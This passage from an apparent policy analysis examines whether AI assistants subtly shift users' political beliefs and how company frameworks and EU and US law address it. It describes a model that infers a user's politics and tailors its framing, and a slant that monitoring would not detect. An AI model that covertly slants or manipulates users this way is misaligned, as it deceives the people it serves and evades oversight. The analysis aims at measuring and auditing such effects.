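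Personalisation can hide a slant from anyone who looks only at averages. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that a model may have moderate views by default and still reinforce whatever each user believes. They cite research in which a model inferred a user's politics and then changed its vocabulary and framing, even on unrelated subjects. If an assistant moved left-leaning users 0.05 SD to the left and an equal number of right-leaning users 0.05 SD to the right, the average would not change, but the gap between the two sides would be 0.1 SD wider than in the holdout group.

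### What companies have committed to

The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind deal with manipulation mainly as something that people might deliberately use a model to do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious risks, originally covered persuasion. The highest risk level, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, required content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, but Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing. A diffuse belief shift would have been far below the old threshold anyway, because no individual is strongly persuaded of anything.

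OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI sets out tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It gives no tiers or estimates for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory". It expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand.

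A diffuse belief shift depends on what people ask and how often. The monitoring that OpenAI describes consists of threat intelligence, classifiers, human review and investigations. These can find a network of fake accounts, but investigators would have no reason to look at an ordinary answer that is slightly slanted.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may change again. In August 2026, Constantin reported that the company was rewriting it after a model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

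Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among its misuse risks, which are harms that "threat actors" could cause with a model. It sets a *critical capability level*, at which, without further safeguards, a model could contribute to severe harm. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, but not for manipulation. An earlier version, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), referred to models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs in high-stakes contexts. A diffuse shift may be systematic, but the change in each person's beliefs is not substantial.

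Google DeepMind measures beliefs directly. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India, on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. The researchers randomly assigned people to a model told to manipulate them, a model without that instruction, or material that involved no AI. They measured how far people's attitudes and choices changed, and how often the models used manipulative tactics. Success at manipulating people on one subject did not predict success on another, which suggests a company cannot test one political issue and assume the result holds for others.

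The group that used a model without manipulative instructions is the most relevant to assistant tone. If the nine studies were the same size and split their participants evenly, each had about 370 people in that group, and the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 0.2 SD. That is far larger than the effect of covert argument about universal basic income. The studies could therefore detect strong manipulation but were too small to rule out a slight slant. The company has published the materials, so others could run larger versions.

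Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for severe risks, provides for risk reports and external review. The company describes its work on political tone separately. It trains Claude to be even-handed on politics, also tells it to be even-handed in the Claude.ai app's system prompt, and runs its even-handedness test before every model launch. Anthropic has published the test's method and questions, and three outside organisations are helping it review how its models handle political conversations and freedom of expression.

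Anthropic also tests whether people could use Claude to run influence operations. In simulated conversations, two of its models responded appropriately 90% and 94% of the time. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could complete more than half the tasks in a test of running such campaigns autonomously. These tests address a serious danger, but a model that refuses every request from a propagandist could still give slanted answers to everyday questions.

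OpenAI sets out its promises about ordinary answers in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI says ChatGPT should be objective by default and should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users. The second rule covers omission, which is part of assistant tone. OpenAI also tests its models for political bias, bans political advertising on its platform, and prohibits campaigns from using its products for mass messaging.

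OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a warning that a model undermines that agency when it privately decides what someone really wants. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

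The Model Spec sets a goal, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). An auditor would also struggle to apply the rule on nudging to the rent control example, because each answer gives both sides and conceals nothing. The problem is only in the proportions across thousands of answers.

These tests and promises concern what a model can do or what it writes, but none commits a company to tracking its users' beliefs from one release to the next.

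### What European law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI practices since February 2025. The ban applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

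An accidental slant would probably not meet several of these tests. Nobody designed it to manipulate, each answer leaves the user able to decide, and a regulator could rarely identify a decision that the slant had changed. A company that secretly instructed its assistant to favour a party would be at greater legal risk, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm.

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply and names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always consider. The code's definition includes the strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour in large populations, and mentions influence that people cannot reasonably detect. This comes fairly close to describing a diffuse belief shift.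 Metaxa and Engler think this definition could include the manipulation of politically relevant answers. But the word "strategic" suggests that someone intends the effect, so a slant that arose by accident in training may not count.

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. They must assess systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse and elections, every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also reduce the risks, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data for studying the risks.

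These duties already apply to some AI answers. Google Search and X are both designated services, so their risk assessments should cover the AI summaries in Google's results and Grok's replies on X. It is less clear whether the duties apply to separate chatbot apps, because the act was written for services that carry other people's content or search the web. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU in 2025, well above the threshold for designation. At the end of that year, the Commission was still considering whether to designate it and had not designated any separate chatbot.

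The main effect of designation would be to give approved researchers access to the company's data. They could ask what share of users' questions on a disputed subject are neutral and what share are leading, which outside auditors need to know to estimate the assistant's average slant. But they could not make the company run a holdout group, because the act gives them no power to order experiments.

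According to the University of Oxford, neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act directly addresses the subtle influence that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in AI-edited posts. A regulator could still use the general duty to assess risks to civic discourse, but it would have to persuade the company, and perhaps a court, that a slight slant in tone counts as such a risk.

### What American law covers

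In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on what it called "woke AI". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can show compliance by disclosing material such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations.

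The order applies to what the government buys, not to the assistants the public uses, although a company may prefer to train one model for both. It concerns intentional bias, so it also does little about an accidental slant. Metaxa and Engler call the order "misguided and harmful". Its disclosure rules could still help auditors if companies published the documents they disclose under it.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI describes these as risks such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A gradual change in opinion is not such an incident, however many people it affects.

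Laws on AI and elections mostly address problems other than the tone of AI assistants. Metaxa and Engler cite a review by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, which found state proposals on election misinformation from chatbots but none that had become law. OpenAI supports two federal bills, neither of which covers the tone of an assistant's ordinary answers. One is against deceptive AI-generated material about candidates, and the other would give election offices guidelines on AI.

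### Objections to monitoring

The proposed surveys would collect political opinions, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. To process them, a company generally needs explicit consent or an exception, such as one for research. Consent is part of the design, but it does not protect people if someone steals the answers or a government demands them.

One protection is to have an outside body store the survey answers while the company keeps the conversations, so that neither has both. Another is *randomised response*. Each person's device tosses a virtual coin, then sends the true answer on heads and a random yes or no on tails. Nobody can tell what an individual thinks, but the company can still estimate the average:

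reported share = 0.5 × true share + 0.25

The coin reduces a 2-point difference between the groups to 1 point, so the surveys need four times as many people. It also makes earlier answers much worse at predicting later ones. If the correlation between them were 0.8 without the coin, each group would have to grow from 4,900 people to about 52,000. A large AI company could recruit that many, but few universities could.

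Through monitoring, a company would also learn which kinds of answer change people's minds. It could use that knowledge to remove a slant or create one. An outside body could reduce this danger by approving each study in advance and allowing only comparisons between versions of the assistant that the company already planned to release. The company would still learn something about persuasion, which may be the strongest reason to limit how many attitudes it tracks.

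Governments could abuse the power to decide what counts as neutral. Political neutrality can conflict with accuracy, and Metaxa and Engler argue that such trade-offs have no objective answer. They cite research suggesting that models optimised for truthfulness may lean left, so a government that demanded equal distance from both parties might be demanding less truthful answers. They also note that Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, predicts that some laws will stop chatbots from giving information about reproductive healthcare.

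A regulator could avoid some of this by requiring companies to publish measurements without setting a target. Several auditors with different definitions of balance could then interpret the results. Even so, published scores give a company that wants government contracts a reason to satisfy whichever definition the current government prefers.

In the United States, the First Amendment also limits what a regulator could demand. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and rejected the idea that a state may correct the balance of private speech. It is less certain how far this protects text that a model generates. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.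 Requiring AI companies to publish the dates of model updates would probably be safer in court than requiring them to publish a bias score, because a date involves no political judgment.

The monitoring programme also relies on companies to investigate themselves. A company that finds a slant has a reason to keep quiet about it, and its internal teams depend on management. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI in July disbanded the team assessing its most serious risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Outsiders could not easily check which account is right, and they would have the same difficulty checking a private monitoring programme.

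An outside body could do the random assignment, set the analysis plan in advance and publish the results whatever they were. The company would still control the software, as Meta did in the 2020 election studies. Metaxa and Engler describe social media companies' past cooperation with researchers as "intermittent and half-hearted", and expect AI companies to face many of the same incentives. They recommend independent monitoring that doesn't need the companies' permission, and legal protection for researchers, because some companies may sue. They also want companies to make research access cheaper, and foundations and universities to share the infrastructure.

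Independent auditors can check part of what a company reports. If the company claims that an update didn't change its assistant's tone on rent control, auditors can ask the assistant the same questions before and after the release. They can't similarly check a claim that users' beliefs stayed the same unless the company lets them survey users of both versions.
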